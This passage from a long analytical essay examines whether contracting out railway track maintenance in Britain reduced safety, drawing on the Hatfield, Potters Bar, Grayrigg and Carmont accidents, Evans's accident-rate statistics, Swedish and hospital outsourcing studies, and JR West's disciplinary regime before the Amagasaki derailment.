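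The replacement rail lay beside the track for six months. Work at Hatfield overran and delayed the job at Welham Green, and people began to suggest dates as late as the start of 2001. Railtrack could have imposed a speed limit on the curve in the meantime but did not. Gray, citing the final official report, writes that the company leaned towards decisions that protected punctuality and was markedly reluctant to impose speed limits.

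The maintenance contractor, part of the engineering group Balfour Beatty, inspected the curve every week. Anyone standing on the track there had four seconds between first seeing an express and its arrival. A train at 115 mph covers about 200 metres in that time. The inspectors therefore often looked at the rail from the walkway beside the line. Even an experienced inspector would struggle to find a hairline crack from there.

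In August 2000, Winsor had reported with alarm that broken rails were increasing across the network. According to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Track record*, he found that the company had tolerated a great many defects and was performing much worse than similar railways.

### The derailment

On 17 October 2000, an express train left King's Cross in London for Leeds at 12:10. Thirteen minutes later it reached a curve near Hatfield at 115 mph, and the outer rail shattered beneath it. The first 35 metres of rail broke into more than 300 pieces, the next 44 metres stayed whole, and the 54 metres after that also broke up.

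The locomotive and the first two coaches stayed on the track, but the rest derailed. The train ran on for about a kilometre. The buffet car struck two structures that held up the overhead electric wires, and four people in it died. More than 70 others were injured, several seriously.

Two days later, Railtrack imposed 81 emergency speed limits on its main lines, the Railway Gazette reported at the time. By Strangleman's account, it went on to impose 1,200, covering 3,200 places where it suspected the same cracking. The timetable collapsed for months.

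Public Finance's *MPs give Railtrack a rough ride* (2000) reports that a House of Commons committee found it "hard to understand" why the emergency repairs were necessary if the earlier maintenance had been adequate. The committee took the repairs as a sign that Railtrack had no confidence in how it had managed its contractors, and called its supervision of safety procedures totally inadequate.

Railtrack did not know which of its cracked rails were likely to break. The safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, presented its first findings within days of the crash and said this form of fatigue was "yet to be fully understood", according to The Independent's *Experts say they don't understand cause of accident*. A company with more engineers might still have slowed hundreds of trains that week, but it would probably have had a better list of places to start.

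### Causes and sentences

In their final report, published in July 2006, the official investigators attributed the derailment to the fracture of a rail that already had many fatigue cracks. They named two underlying causes: Balfour Beatty's maintenance company had failed to manage the inspection and maintenance of the rail effectively, and Railtrack had failed to manage Balfour Beatty's work effectively.

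The investigators' interviews with Railtrack's staff provide the clearest evidence that it was not an informed customer. The man responsible for quality standards in the zone that included Hatfield told them, "I do not have knowledge of railway engineering nor railway safety". His job description required excellent knowledge of both. The zone's compliance and engineering manager said he could not follow discussions of track work at Hitchin, further up the line, because they were too technical. Both men were supposed to help Railtrack judge whether its contractor was doing the job properly.

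The investigators also recommended that the industry pay more attention to assessing risk when it decides not to act, the trade magazine Building reported. This fits Welham Green, where nobody seems to have decided that trains should keep running until 2001 at full speed over a cracked rail. People postponed the work several times, each time without lowering the speed.

Prosecutors charged five managers and two companies with manslaughter and breaches of health and safety law. They dropped the manslaughter charge against Network Rail, which had inherited Railtrack's liabilities, and the judge threw out the other manslaughter charges in July 2005. Balfour Beatty then pleaded guilty to breaking health and safety law, and the court convicted Network Rail of the same in September. The judge fined Balfour Beatty £10 million and Network Rail £3.5 million. *Hatfield train crash*, a statement by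 Irwin Mitchell, the law firm that represented the families of the dead, reports that he called the case one of the worst examples of sustained industrial negligence he had seen. *Company's rail crash fine reduced to £7.5m* (Taylor, 2006) reports that the Court of Appeal cut Balfour Beatty's fine to £7.5 million in July 2006 because it thought the gap between the two fines was too wide.

The judges thus held the contractor more to blame than the client. But they were deciding who had broken the law, so the fines don't show which company had lost more knowledge.

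### Programmes against the old railway culture

Railtrack's managers lacked railway experience partly by design. Strangleman's doctoral thesis, *Railway and grade* (1998), used documents, interviews and observation to study London Underground and the companies that had been part of British Rail. He found that managers had set up programmes to change an older "railroad culture", which they and successive governments blamed for the industry's poor results. Strangleman disputed this account of the past. He argued that the workforce had created its own culture over generations, and that attempts to replace it were misguided and sometimes harmed the organisation.

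Strangleman's interviews suggest one way this could happen. In 1997, a Railtrack manager with more than thirty years' experience told him that in important operational meetings, only he and one colleague had worked on the railway for long. When the manager mentioned an incident from fifteen or twenty years earlier, younger but more senior colleagues rolled their eyes. After that, he usually kept quiet for the sake of his career. A signalman in his sixties told Strangleman in 1995 that the new managers' eyes glazed over when old railwaymen talked about the past.

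Both experienced men still worked for the company and remembered what they had learned, but the company no longer used their knowledge. Staff lists would not have shown this loss. It ought to be easier to reverse than a loss through redundancy, but only until such people retire.

According to Strangleman, the industry made 40,000 to 60,000 people redundant during the restructuring of the early and middle 1990s. Railtrack's chief executive, Gerald Corbett, had previously been finance director of a drinks company, and reportedly boasted that he had replaced 60 of Railtrack's top 100 people. At the time of the crash, only two board members had an engineering background.

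Strangleman also quotes a 2001 *Financial Times* report that track gangs had once known their own stretch of line intimately, but that after privatisation workers moved from job to job with little local knowledge and were told not to talk to rival firms' workers. If this was common, track workers lost more than train drivers did, since the drivers kept in touch across companies. A patroller who is moved to a new area every few months has no section of his own and no colleague taking over from him who would notice what he missed.

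Strangleman's evidence is limited because he is openly hostile to privatisation and none of the workers he quotes (a signalman, a manager and a union official) maintained the track at Welham Green. Complaints that skill has disappeared are also weak evidence that it has, because railway people have always complained of decline, as he acknowledges. Some dated it from the end of steam in the 1960s, others from the mergers of 1923, and contractors in the 1840s were already complaining that navvies (the labourers who dug the lines) were worse than they used to be.

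A later doctoral thesis at the University of York, Forsdike's *Unforeseen consequences* (2018), studied the knowledge that railway managers needed to design new passenger services between 1963 and 2016. Privatisation ended a management training system that had existed for some 80 years. Forsdike distinguishes technical facts, which the industry has kept trying to write down, from an understanding of the wider context, which tends to be tacit. She concludes that a company can write down only some of its knowledge and that relying too heavily on written sources is risky. The thesis supports the idea that splitting up the railway interrupted the way managers learned, but it concerns timetables and services, so it can't show that anyone became worse at maintaining track.

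The accidents themselves may also have left front-line staff with less practice in using their judgement. In 2005, the consultants Arthur D. Little told the government that the industry had become over-cautious after a series of disasters. Their examples included decisions that had passed from competent front-line staff to more senior people, according to The Independent's *Report slates railways for being `risk averse'*.

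### Potters Bar

On 10 May 2002, another train derailed at Potters Bar station, a few miles south of Hatfield. It was travelling at nearly 100 mph over a set of points, the movable rails that switch trains from one track to another. Bolts were missing from the points. Six passengers and a pedestrian died, and 76 people were injured.

Jarvis, the maintenance contractor, suggested that sabotage caused the Potters Bar train crash, but the Health and Safety Executive ruled that out in 2003. *Inquiry finds flawed maintenance most likely cause of Potters Bar train crash* (Public Finance, 2005) reports that the industry's safety body, after its own three-year inquiry, found "no conclusive evidence of any one cause". The inquiry panel thought sabotage highly unlikely and pointed to flawed maintenance as a likely cause. It also questioned how railway staff secured certain nuts, because the method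 itself could cause them to work loose.

The inquiry's findings on Potters Bar are too uncertain to show what contracting out did to the railway, although people often cite the derailment alongside Hatfield as proof. If the method of fastening was to blame, a skilled and conscientious worker who followed it could have left the points in a dangerous state. If someone neglected the points, we would still need to know whether that person lacked skill, time or interest. Two of the inquiry's recommendations do concern knowledge that was not reaching the people who needed it. The panel wanted better ways to report track defects and to handle public complaints about rough rides.

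### Whether British Rail would have done better

Kemp writes in his case study that British Rail had never managed the contact between wheel and rail particularly well. Its researchers had studied rolling contact fatigue in the 1970s, but British Rail never mentioned it in the requirements for its locomotives or coaches. Kemp thinks this was probably because no simple rule would have prevented the fatigue. His account complicates the one critics of privatisation often give of Hatfield, in which British Rail knew how to look after track and its successors lost that knowledge.

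He attributed the fatigue to many separate decisions, each reasonable in isolation. Designers wanted smaller wheels to lower the floors and make boarding easier for passengers in wheelchairs, but a smaller wheel presses harder on the rail. Trains became faster and heavier. The coaches in the Hatfield train had wheel assemblies more than twice as stiff as those of the previous standard coach, so their axles turned less readily into curves and dragged more on the rail. The locomotive put 1,200 kilowatts through each axle, compared with about 330 for the type it replaced. Trackside devices were supposed to grease passing wheels, but many did not work, and privatisation had left it unclear whether the train companies or Railtrack was responsible for the greasing.

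British Rail had ordered this train, and if British Rail had survived, it would probably have had cracked rails at Welham Green too. Kemp argues that by 2000 inspection and maintenance were the only real protection left, and Railtrack lacked the money, machinery and expert knowledge to do enough of either. He mainly blames governance. After the government split up the railway, he says, no person or organisation was accountable for the safety of the whole system, and engineers from the different companies had no forum where they could agree on a compromise. He does not think separate ownership is dangerous in itself, since flying is very safe even though airlines, airports and air traffic controllers belong to different organisations.

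Kemp has an interest in how the crash is explained. He was engineering director of the company that built the locomotive, and at the time of the crash he was in charge of safety in Britain for Alstom, which had taken over the builder of the coaches. A train builder might well prefer to blame governance rather than a powerful locomotive and stiff coaches. But he declares this interest, and his own appendix gives the figures for the locomotive's power and the coaches' stiffness.

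His account allows for lost knowledge, and he writes that Hatfield showed a "rupture of corporate memory". But much of the relevant knowledge was explicit. Researchers had studied the fatigue decades earlier, the warning about the specification was in a letter, and Railtrack's engineers had put the curve near the top of a list. The engineers knew enough to have new rail delivered. Railtrack lacked people who both understood that the job could not wait until January and had the authority to stop or slow the trains until it was done. The delay payments would have made the decision to stop or slow trains harder even for a well-informed manager.

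The evidence that track workers lost practical skill is weaker. According to the official report, Railtrack's head of track said in May 1999 that insufficiently skilled work was causing more rails to break. Gray also lists poor jointing and packing of stone under the rail among the things that strained the steel at Welham Green, along with train wheels that were no longer round.

Rails laid on the curve in 1982 lasted 13 years, until 1995, but their replacements needed changing within five. Less skilled maintenance could explain the difference, but so could a change in trains, because older, less powerful ones ran on the earlier rails for much of their life.

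## Whether contracting out made railways less safe, and what bringing work back changed

The Hatfield derailment happened on a railway that had contracted out its track maintenance, but British Rail had fatal derailments too. To judge whether the change made railways less safe, we need to estimate how many accidents Britain would have had if British Rail had continued. Andrew Evans, a professor of transport risk management at Imperial College London, estimated this in *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain* (2007).

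### Extending British Rail's trend

Evans used official data on almost all fatal railway accidents from 1967 to 2003 and the most important non-fatal train accidents. British Rail had reduced the rate of every main class of accident over the 27 years before privatisation began in 1994. Evans fitted a curve to the rate for each class, extended it to 2003, and treated the extension as what British Rail would have achieved without privatisation.

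His later review, *The economics of railway safety* (2013), gives the general form of such a curve. The average number of accidents in year *t* is

*a × k × exp(bt)*,

where *k* is the distance that trains ran that year, *a* sets the overall level and *b* is the yearly rate of change. For fatal train collisions and derailments, British Rail's rate fell by about 5% a year, which halves it roughly every 14 years. The private companies had to keep up this pace just to match the estimate. If they had only held accident rates where British Rail left them, Evans would have recorded a deterioration.

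Evans repeated his main results in *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010), an OECD report he wrote for an intergovernmental research centre. These results cover the first nine or ten years after privatisation, depending on the type of accident.

| Class of accident | British Rail's yearly trend | Expected | Observed | Difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents to individuals, such as a person struck by a train (excluding trespassers) | −3.6% | 319 | 209 | −110 (26) |
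| Fatal train collisions, derailments and overruns | −5.0% | 10.8 | 9 | −1.8 (5.0) |
| Fatal collisions between trains and road vehicles | −1.5% | 43.5 | 28 | −15.5 (11.4) |
| Significant train accidents, mostly non-fatal (including metros) | −4.3% | 1,146 | 915 | −231 (55) |

Every class had fewer accidents than expected. Chance is usually an unlikely explanation once a difference is about twice its standard error, and only the differences for accidents to individuals and significant train accidents are that large.

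One exception was the number of people killed in train collisions and derailments, which was 59 when Evans had expected about 40. The excess came from the 1999 collision at Ladbroke Grove in London, in which 31 people died after a driver passed a red signal. Evans saw no specific link between privatisation and the number of deaths there, partly because British Rail would have run the same types of train. Deaths per accident also vary so much that an excess of 19 could easily be due to chance.

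Evans found no evidence that privatisation had made the railway less safe. He did not claim that it had made the railway safer, since accidents might have fallen faster after 1994 for other reasons. One possible reason is closer inspection. The government's Railway Inspectorate had about 35 staff throughout the 1980s and about 70 by the end of March 1994, partly to prepare for privatisation and partly in response to earlier accidents.

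His comparison also covers the whole reform, in which the government sold the companies, separated the track from the trains, let in new operators and contracted out maintenance within a few years. If contractors maintained the track less well but train companies became better at preventing falls from trains, the totals could still have improved.

### How large an effect the figures could miss

Fatal train accidents are so rare that even a substantial change in risk can be hard to detect. If they occur independently at an average of *m* in some period, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly *n* as *mⁿe⁻ᵐ/n!*.

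Suppose a railway would have averaged 5 fatal accidents a decade under its old arrangements, and contracting out raised that average by 30%, to 6.5. A statistician who wanted to keep the risk of a false alarm below 5% would need to see at least 10 accidents in a decade before concluding that the railway had become less safe, because a railway that averages 5 has 9 or more in about 7% of decades and 10 or more in about 3%. But a railway that averages 6.5 has 10 or more in only about 12% of decades, so the statistician would miss the increase about seven times in eight.

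Evans's own figures are slightly larger, with 10.8 accidents expected and 9 observed. If the true average after privatisation had been 15.7, the chance of seeing 9 or fewer would still have been 5%. The count is therefore consistent with anything from a large fall in accidents to a rise of about 45%.

That range doesn't account for uncertainty about how many fatal accidents British Rail would have had. The estimate of 10.8 has a standard error of 4.0, because British Rail had few fatal accidents and the slope of the curve is uncertain. If British Rail would have had 6.8 accidents, one standard error below the estimate, then 9 accidents was an increase of about a third. A four-in-five chance of detecting a 30% increase would require about 75 expected accidents, which would take around 70 years at 10.8 a decade.

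The larger classes do not have this problem. Even after adding two standard errors, the estimate for significant train accidents is over a hundred fewer than expected. If the extended trend is a fair guide, that is very hard to reconcile with a general rise of 30% in such accidents. But the classes don't separate accidents caused by poor maintenance from those caused by drivers, signallers or vandals. A fall in the number of people struck by trains is also weak evidence of whether anyone could still recognise a dangerous rail.

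### Wolmar's objection

The journalist Christian Wolmar had reached the opposite conclusion by reconstructing individual accidents, especially Ladbroke Grove and Hatfield. He argued that the decisions and failures behind them resulted from how the government had broken up the railway, and that the accidents would not have happened under British Rail.

Evans thought this plausible but impossible to prove, and he replied that British Rail might have had other accidents instead. Investigators examined the crashes that followed privatisation in detail, but they could not examine any that the new companies may have prevented, so almost any reform will look harmful if we judge it only by its accidents.

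In *A whistle stop tour of polemic* (Times Higher Education, 2006), a review of Wolmar's *On the Wrong Line*, the economic historian Timothy Leunig complained that Wolmar mentioned Evans's research only to dismiss it as "hypothetical". The review is hostile throughout, but Leunig is right that this is a poor reason to reject the research. Evans did have to imagine a British Rail that survived until 2003, but Wolmar did the same when he said that such a railway would have avoided Hatfield.

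Wolmar's approach is better for finding out how an accident happened. Accident rates could not have revealed that a Railtrack manager responsible for quality standards knew nothing about railway engineering. The evidence from Hatfield can show that missing expertise contributed to four deaths, even if Evans is right that the railway as a whole became safer.

### Other countries and industries

In a review for the OECD, Evans found few similar studies elsewhere. International comparisons help little because countries define accidents differently and some run mostly freight. A useful study has to follow one country for a long time, using the same definitions throughout.

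The United States has suitable records, but its railways had always been private. The change there was economic deregulation, mainly in 1980, when the companies became free to set prices and choose which traffic to carry. Ian Savage, one of the economists whose work Evans reviewed, found that safety had worsened in the 1960s because railways in financial difficulty stopped investing in their track while running heavier freight cars on it. Derailments from broken rails rose sharply. After the reforms, deaths fell among railway staff, people at level crossings and, to a lesser extent, trespassers.

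Savage attributed the improvement partly to better finances and partly to stronger federal regulation, which ensured that some of the new money went into track and trains. Federal grants for level crossings also helped. Clarke and Loeb, who studied deaths between 1976 and 1992, likewise suspected that higher profits explained the fall after deregulation. These findings concern money and regulation more than knowledge, but they show that a railway can let its rails deteriorate without contracting anything out.

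Evans also described two wider reviews. Rune Elvik (2006) found 25 usable studies of transport deregulation, but only two covered railways, Savage's and an early version of Evans's own. He concluded that deregulation did not appear to have harmed safety, but warned that the link between deregulation and safer railways was only a statistical association. Matt Egan and colleagues (2007) searched for studies of privatisation in any industry in rich countries since 1945. From more than 13,000 titles, they found 11 usable studies, including one by Evans. They found no robust evidence that privatisation increased injuries among workers or customers, but the most reliable study found more stress-related illness among employees after a privatisation that cut jobs.

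Egan and colleagues wrote that much of the debate over privatisation had been "conducted in an empirical void". The reviews add little evidence on British railways because both relied on Evans, so agreement among the two reviews and Evans should not count as three separate findings.

### Swedish track and English hospitals

Researchers can learn more about contracting out when the outcomes they study happen often and organisations contract out the same work at different times, as with Swedish track maintenance. The state rail administration used its own staff to maintain the track until 2002, when it began to put the work out to competitive tender one area at a time. *Assessing the Cost Impact of Competitive Tendering in Rail Infrastructure Maintenance Services* (Kristofer Odolinski and Andrew Smith, 2016) compares areas before and after the change, using data from 1999 to 2011.

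They estimated that tendering reduced maintenance costs by about 11% and found no accompanying fall in quality, judged by measures such as track geometry and the number of derailments. Track geometry is a much more sensitive measure than fatal accidents, because measuring trains record it over the whole network whether or not anything goes wrong.

The gradual introduction of tendering strengthens this study, because areas still waiting for a tender show how costs were changing without it. But the administration decided which areas to tender first, and if it began where savings were easiest, the estimate would exaggerate what tendering could do elsewhere. Odolinski and Smith could allow for fixed differences between areas, but not for everything officials knew when they chose.

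Swedish tendering was also less disruptive than British privatisation. The state's own maintenance division could bid and won many of the contracts, so in those areas much of the knowledge stayed with the people who had always done the work. The study shows that competition can save money without visible damage to the track, but it cannot show what would happen after twenty or thirty years, when the client's last engineers with maintenance experience have retired.

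Contracting out had a less favourable result in English hospitals. Veronica Toffolutti and colleagues (2017), in *Outsourcing cleaning services increases MRSA incidence*, compared 126 acute hospital trusts (the bodies that run one or more hospitals) between 2010 and 2014. MRSA is a bacterium that resists several common antibiotics and can spread on hands and surfaces. Trusts that contracted out their cleaning had on average 2.28 MRSA infections per 100,000 days patients spent in a bed, compared with 1.46 in trusts with their own cleaners.

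For a trust with 300,000 bed-days a year, this is the difference between about 7 infections and about 4. A single trust could not be sure of such a gap from one year's figures, but it can be detected across 126 trusts and several years. Patients in the trusts with contractors also rated the wards as less clean, and staff there were less satisfied with the availability of handwashing facilities. Contracted cleaning cost less, not counting the cost of treating any extra infections.

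This was still an observational study, and trusts did not choose their cleaners at random. A trust with old buildings, crowded wards or little money might have been more likely both to hire a contractor and to have infections. Toffolutti and colleagues adjusted for several differences between trusts, but could not adjust for those they had not measured. The "increases" in the title is a stronger claim than the design supports.

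Shimaa Elkomy, Graham Cookson and Simon Jones reached a similar result in *Cheap and Dirty* (2019). They studied 130 trusts over roughly the same years and found that private cleaners cost less, but the hospitals they cleaned were dirtier. Because the two studies used many of the same hospitals and records, an unmeasured difference between trusts could have biased both results.

If contracting out did cause the infections, it most likely did so through reduced staffing rather than lost expertise. Toffolutti and colleagues found that trusts with contractors had fewer cleaners per bed, and fewer people can clean fewer surfaces however skilled they are. This is the damage *b(e)* in Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's model. The same model may help to explain why Swedish track did better. A client can write the permitted gap between two rails into a contract and send a train to measure it, but it is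 harder to specify how carefully somebody wipes a bed frame.

### Network Rail takes maintenance back

Network Rail began by running maintenance itself in a few areas to learn what the work involved and what it should cost. In October 2003 Jarvis, the contractor at Potters Bar, said it was giving up its maintenance contracts. Later that month Network Rail announced that it would take over all routine track maintenance. The transfer finished in the summer of 2004 and added about 15,000 people to its staff.

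Network Rail wanted to regain the control of costs that Railtrack had lost under its later contracts at least as much as it wanted skill. With maintenance in-house, it could see how many people a job took, standardise methods that had varied between contractors, and move staff and machines between areas. It also no longer had to argue with maintenance contractors over when worn track needed renewal.

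The transfer mostly changed who employed the workers. The same people kept patrolling the track, often with the same supervisor, so Network Rail regained whatever knowledge had survived the contracts. It did not regain the experience lost when the contractors cut their workforce, and new recruits still had to learn the trade from whoever remained.

Broken rails are common enough to count every year, so they give a rough check on what bringing maintenance in-house achieved. Official counts fell from about 950 in 1998–99 to fewer than 200 in 2006–07, but they had already fallen by more than half by 2002–03, while contractors were still doing the work. After Hatfield, the railway replaced large amounts of rail, ground the surface of other rails to remove small cracks, and improved its ultrasonic testing. Network Rail continued those programmes, so we can't tell how much of the later fall came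 from bringing the work in-house.

### The missed inspection at Grayrigg

On 23 February 2007, a Virgin express from London to Glasgow derailed on a set of points near Grayrigg in Cumbria at about 95 mph. One passenger died and more than 80 people were injured. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) found that the bars holding the points' moving rails in position had failed after their fastenings deteriorated. One of those rails then moved too close to the fixed rail beside it, and the train's wheels took the wrong path.

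Network Rail's own staff were responsible for the points. A routine patrol was due to inspect them on 18 February, five days before the derailment. A supervisor had agreed to combine the patrol with an inspection of his own, but he did not go as far as the points, and nobody noticed in time. If he had examined them, he would have had a good chance of seeing that parts were loose or missing.

The informal arrangement seemed sensible because it saved a second person a walk along a busy main line where daylight access was scarce. But it also meant that one man's lapse caused two checks to be missed. No one at Grayrigg asked on Monday what the points looked like, as a colleague in a well-functioning occupational community might have.

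As well as the supervisor's lapse, RAIB found that Network Rail did not properly understand the forces on this type of points or how its bars and fastenings failed. Less than five years earlier, fastenings had also failed on points at Potters Bar, which a contractor maintained. After Network Rail brought the workers in-house, they still had much the same equipment, similar inspection routines and the same gap in engineering knowledge. A court fined Network Rail £4 million in 2012.

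*Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (Evans, 2020) counts fatal collisions, derailments and overruns up to the end of 2019, so Grayrigg can be compared with the accidents under contractors. There were ten in 1987–1991, six in 1992–1996, three in 1997–2001, one in 2002–2006, one in 2007–2011 and none in 2012–2019.

Much of this improvement came from the Train Protection and Warning System, which Britain introduced after Ladbroke Grove and which can brake a train that passes a red signal. Accidents that automatic train protection could not have prevented also became rarer, from six in 1987–1991 to four in 1992–1996 and then one in each of the next three five-year periods. The last three, Hatfield, Potters Bar and Grayrigg, all involved failures of the track or points. Contractors were responsible for maintenance in two of these cases and Network Rail's own staff in the other.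 Three accidents are too few to show which way of organising maintenance was safer.

### The drain at Carmont

After bringing maintenance in-house, Network Rail still paid other companies for much of its renewal and construction work. One of them, Carillion, built a drain in 2011 and 2012 for a steep slope beside the line at Carmont in Aberdeenshire. The drain was a gravel-filled trench with a perforated pipe at the bottom.

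Early on 12 August 2020, very heavy rain fell on the slope and washed gravel and soil out of the trench onto the track. A passenger train hit the debris at 73 mph, derailed and struck the side of a bridge. The driver, the conductor and a passenger died, and the other six people on board were injured.

RAIB's 2022 report found that Carillion had not built the drain to its design. The company had built a low earth bank across the slope, although the drawings did not show one. In the storm, this bank steered a large flow of water towards the trench, which could not withstand it. RAIB thought that the people running the project for Network Rail had probably not known about the change. It also found no evidence that anyone had inspected the upper part of the drain since its completion, because Network Rail had never entered that part in its maintenance system.

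Network Rail failed as an informed customer here, though in an unusual way. It had plenty of engineers in 2012, and one of them could have compared the finished slope with the drawings. But it needed someone on site to do this, and a reliable way to pass the result to the people who would look after the drain. Carillion had gone out of business by the time of the accident, so its staff were no longer there to ask about the bank.

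Unwritten judgement might have provided a last protection at Carmont. Storm damage had already closed parts of the line that morning, and the driver asked the signaller whether he needed to go slower than usual. The signaller said normal speed was fine. The control room had not imposed a lower speed, and the rule book, which many of the drivers Fisher and Chung interviewed had quoted to win their arguments, did not require one. A court fined Network Rail £6.7 million in 2023.

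A few months before the Carmont accident, Evans estimated that Britain could expect an average of 0.17 fatal train collisions, derailments and overruns a year, even though there had been none since 2007. At that rate, the chance of at least one in any given year is about 16%. Carmont could therefore have happened without the railway suddenly becoming more dangerous, and the earlier years without such an accident did not prove that every drain was in good order.

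### Contracted track workers today

Britain's railways remain safe by historical standards, but some measures of risk have worsened recently. *Rail safety* (2025), from the regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), reports 14 accidental deaths among passengers and the public in the year to March 2025, excluding trespassers. Eleven were on the main line and three on the London Underground. Two railway workers also died. One of the passengers died when two trains collided at Talerddig in Wales. According to RSSB, trains passed signals at danger 306 times that year, 6% more than the year before, and there were 20 potentially high-risk train accidents, the most since 2019–20.

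In June 2026, a train passed a red signal near Elstow in Bedfordshire and ran into a stationary one, killing its driver. Over 160 passengers were injured, according to White's *Interim report released on Elstow train collision in Bedfordshire*. RAIB is still investigating why the driver did not stop, so it is too early to link the collision to how the work was organised.

The annual figures and Elstow provide little evidence about contractors. Track workers' own safety is more relevant, because contractors' staff and Network Rail's staff often work on the same sites. Britain has largely moved from using lookouts, who warn workers when a train is coming, to closing the line while people work. RAIB's *Annual Report for 2025* says this is safer, but lists several near misses in which workers did not understand which lines were closed or where the safe area ended. A train killed a track worker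 at Radlett in Hertfordshire in March 2026.

That sort of misunderstanding is more likely when people do not know the site or one another. This was a long-standing complaint about workers who moved from job to job after privatisation, but it can also happen to a settled gang that has stopped checking. ORR (2026) plans to inspect how Network Rail and its contractors manage risks and workers' welfare on closed sections of track. ORR also warned that financial pressure had affected renewals. When Network Rail defers renewals, it must show that it has assessed the risk and put suitable protection in place, which Railtrack failed to do at Welham Green.

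The main track workers' union, the RMT, wants the railway to employ contracted track workers directly. It argues that people on insecure contracts are less likely to stop a job or report a hazard, because they may not be asked back. The RMT has its own interest in this change, because directly employed staff would be easier to organise. But its argument is reasonable and resembles Fisher and Chung's suggestion that secure jobs help train drivers to challenge their employers.

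Direct employment has not ended the dispute over cuts, however. The RMT's strikes of 2022 and 2023 were partly about Network Rail's plan to reduce its own maintenance workforce and replace some routine manual work with sensors and other technology. Network Rail said this would be safer and more efficient, while the union said it would make accidents more likely. Network Rail could help test the union's claim about contracts by comparing how many near misses agency workers and its own staff report per hour on similar sites. Fewer reports from agency workers would not by themselves show that they were safer, because the union claims that these workers keep quiet.

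## Punishment for delay at JR West and the Amagasaki derailment

The RMT argues that insecure contracts keep track workers quiet about hazards, but permanent employees can also have reasons to keep quiet. West Japan Railway (JR West), which runs trains around Osaka, employed its own drivers. When they made mistakes, the company took them off driving, which cut their pay. On 25 April 2005, one of its drivers asked his conductor to play down a mistake. Minutes later, their train entered a curve at Amagasaki far too fast and hit a block of flats, killing the driver and 106 passengers and injuring 562 people.

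The fullest account of the crash is the Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission's *鉄道事故調査報告書* (2007), the final report by the Japanese government's investigators.

### A timetable without slack

In April 1987, Japan split its national railway into a freight company and six regional passenger companies, including JR West. JR West became fully private in March 2004, according to Railway Gazette. Around Osaka, it competed with older private lines such as Hankyu and added more trains to timetables that were already tight.

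JR West cut the minimum running time between Takarazuka and Amagasaki by 50 seconds in three steps, partly for commercial reasons. By 2005 the minimum was 15 minutes 35 seconds, only 28 seconds more than the calculated running time. The timetable allowed the train that crashed exactly that minimum, plus 50 seconds for its three stops, and the commission concluded that this left no slack. On the morning of the crash, crowds and late arrivals held the train up, and it left its second stop 35 seconds late.

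Drivers could try to make up lost time by braking later for stations, but they risked overshooting the platform. Four weeks before the crash, the transport ministry had reprimanded JR West because its trains kept overshooting platforms.

### Days off the train

JR West called its treatment of drivers who made mistakes *nikkin kyoiku*, or "day-shift education". A manager took the driver off the trains, put him on office hours and had him write reports about what he had done. Drivers could receive it for passing a red signal, stopping in the wrong place or turning up late. The company's guidelines listed sensible aims, such as finding the cause and teaching any missing skill, but left the length and content to each depot's manager.

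In the Osaka area, drivers went through this retraining 321 times in the two years to March 2005. Half the cases lasted three days or less, and the longest lasted 44 days. Drivers lost their driving allowances during retraining. Ryujiro Takami, the 23-year-old driver at Amagasaki, had spent 13 days in retraining in June 2004 after overrunning a station by about 100 metres. It cost him about 47,000 yen in pay and allowances, and the company took another 50,000 yen from his bonus. He had also spent five days in retraining for two earlier mistakes as a conductor.

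Takami told a friend that he had to copy out company mottoes and could not see the point. He told a woman he knew that he had to ask permission to go to the toilet, and that one more mistake would end his time as a driver. Another driver from his depot, who had left a train full of passengers unattended, described standing on a platform for several days and greeting the driver of every train that came in. The most stressful part for him was being seen by his colleagues.

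Not everyone at the depot objected. Managers had taken a third driver off the trains for over a month because he had reported a fatal accident badly. He said that writing about the accident had taught him how he reacted in an emergency. The depot's manager denied allegations by the company's critics that he made people pull weeds or clean toilets. He thought employers had to discipline the young because families and schools no longer did.

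The commission recommended that JR West put more practical driving instruction into retraining and rely less on exhortation. Ordinary training also had gaps. The company's rules called for annotated charts, with photographs, that showed drivers where to accelerate and brake, but only one of its 52 depots had made a full set. A manager in Osaka said the depots were too busy dealing with accidents to prepare them. Takami's depot had tested the driving of 53 of its 131 drivers in the previous year, including Takami.

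When the commission surveyed drivers at Takami's depot, half thought a train could take the Amagasaki curve at 120 km/h or more without overturning. The commission's simplified calculation put the limit for a fully loaded front carriage at 104 km/h. This was explicit knowledge that the company could have taught in an afternoon and that no driver could safely have learned from experience.

### The morning of 25 April

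Takami made his first serious mistake that morning at 8:54, as he brought an empty train into Takarazuka. He crossed a set of points at about 65 km/h, where the limit was 40, and an automatic system applied the emergency brake. The rules required him to call the control centre before releasing it, but he didn't. The system stopped him again at the platform. He then sat in the cab for almost three minutes before walking to the other end of the train, which usually took a driver about one minute. When the conductor asked whether the automatic brake had stopped them, Takami walked past without answering.

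The train left Takarazuka with passengers at 9:04. At Itami, its third stop, Takami braked at least seven seconds too late and ran 72 metres past the stopping point. He had to reverse and left Itami 80 seconds behind schedule. The commission thought he might still have been preoccupied with what had happened at Takarazuka.

Takami's choice of brake at Itami may show how the company's rules affected drivers. After a warning that he was approaching too fast, the emergency brake would probably still have stopped the train in the right place. He instead used the ordinary brake together with a reserve brake meant for when the other brakes failed. Drivers had to report any use of the emergency brake at the end of a shift, but not of the reserve brake. The commission thought that Takami either wanted to avoid making a report or believed, as many of his colleagues did, that his combination of brakes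 was stronger.

Soon after leaving Itami, Takami called the conductor on the train's internal telephone and asked him to "knock a bit off", or words to that effect. The conductor understood that Takami wanted him to report a shorter overrun, and replied that the train had overrun by quite a long way. Just then, a passenger rapped on the conductor's window to demand an apology for the delay. The conductor hung up to deal with him, so Takami may have thought the conductor had refused.

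In fact, the conductor did what Takami wanted and radioed the control centre that the train had overrun by eight metres, although he believed it was 30 or 40. He had heard that drivers were punished lightly for overruns of about five metres, but thought nobody would believe a figure that low. He later told investigators that he knew Takami by sight and wanted to help him.

Takami could hear the radio call in his cab. The train had reached about 125 km/h, over the line's limit of 120, and was coasting towards a curve with a limit of 70. It passed the point where he should have braked as the controller was repeating the figure of eight metres, or within about five seconds after. He braked 16 to 22 seconds late, when the train was already in the curve.

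Early reports disagreed about the train's speed. Railway Gazette printed 126 km/h in 2005, but the commission's final figure for its speed entering the curve was about 116 km/h. The sideways force on a train in a curve rises with the square of its speed, so at 116 km/h it was about 2.7 times what it would have been at 70 km/h. The first carriage toppled to the left, and the next four derailed behind it.

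### How sure the commission was

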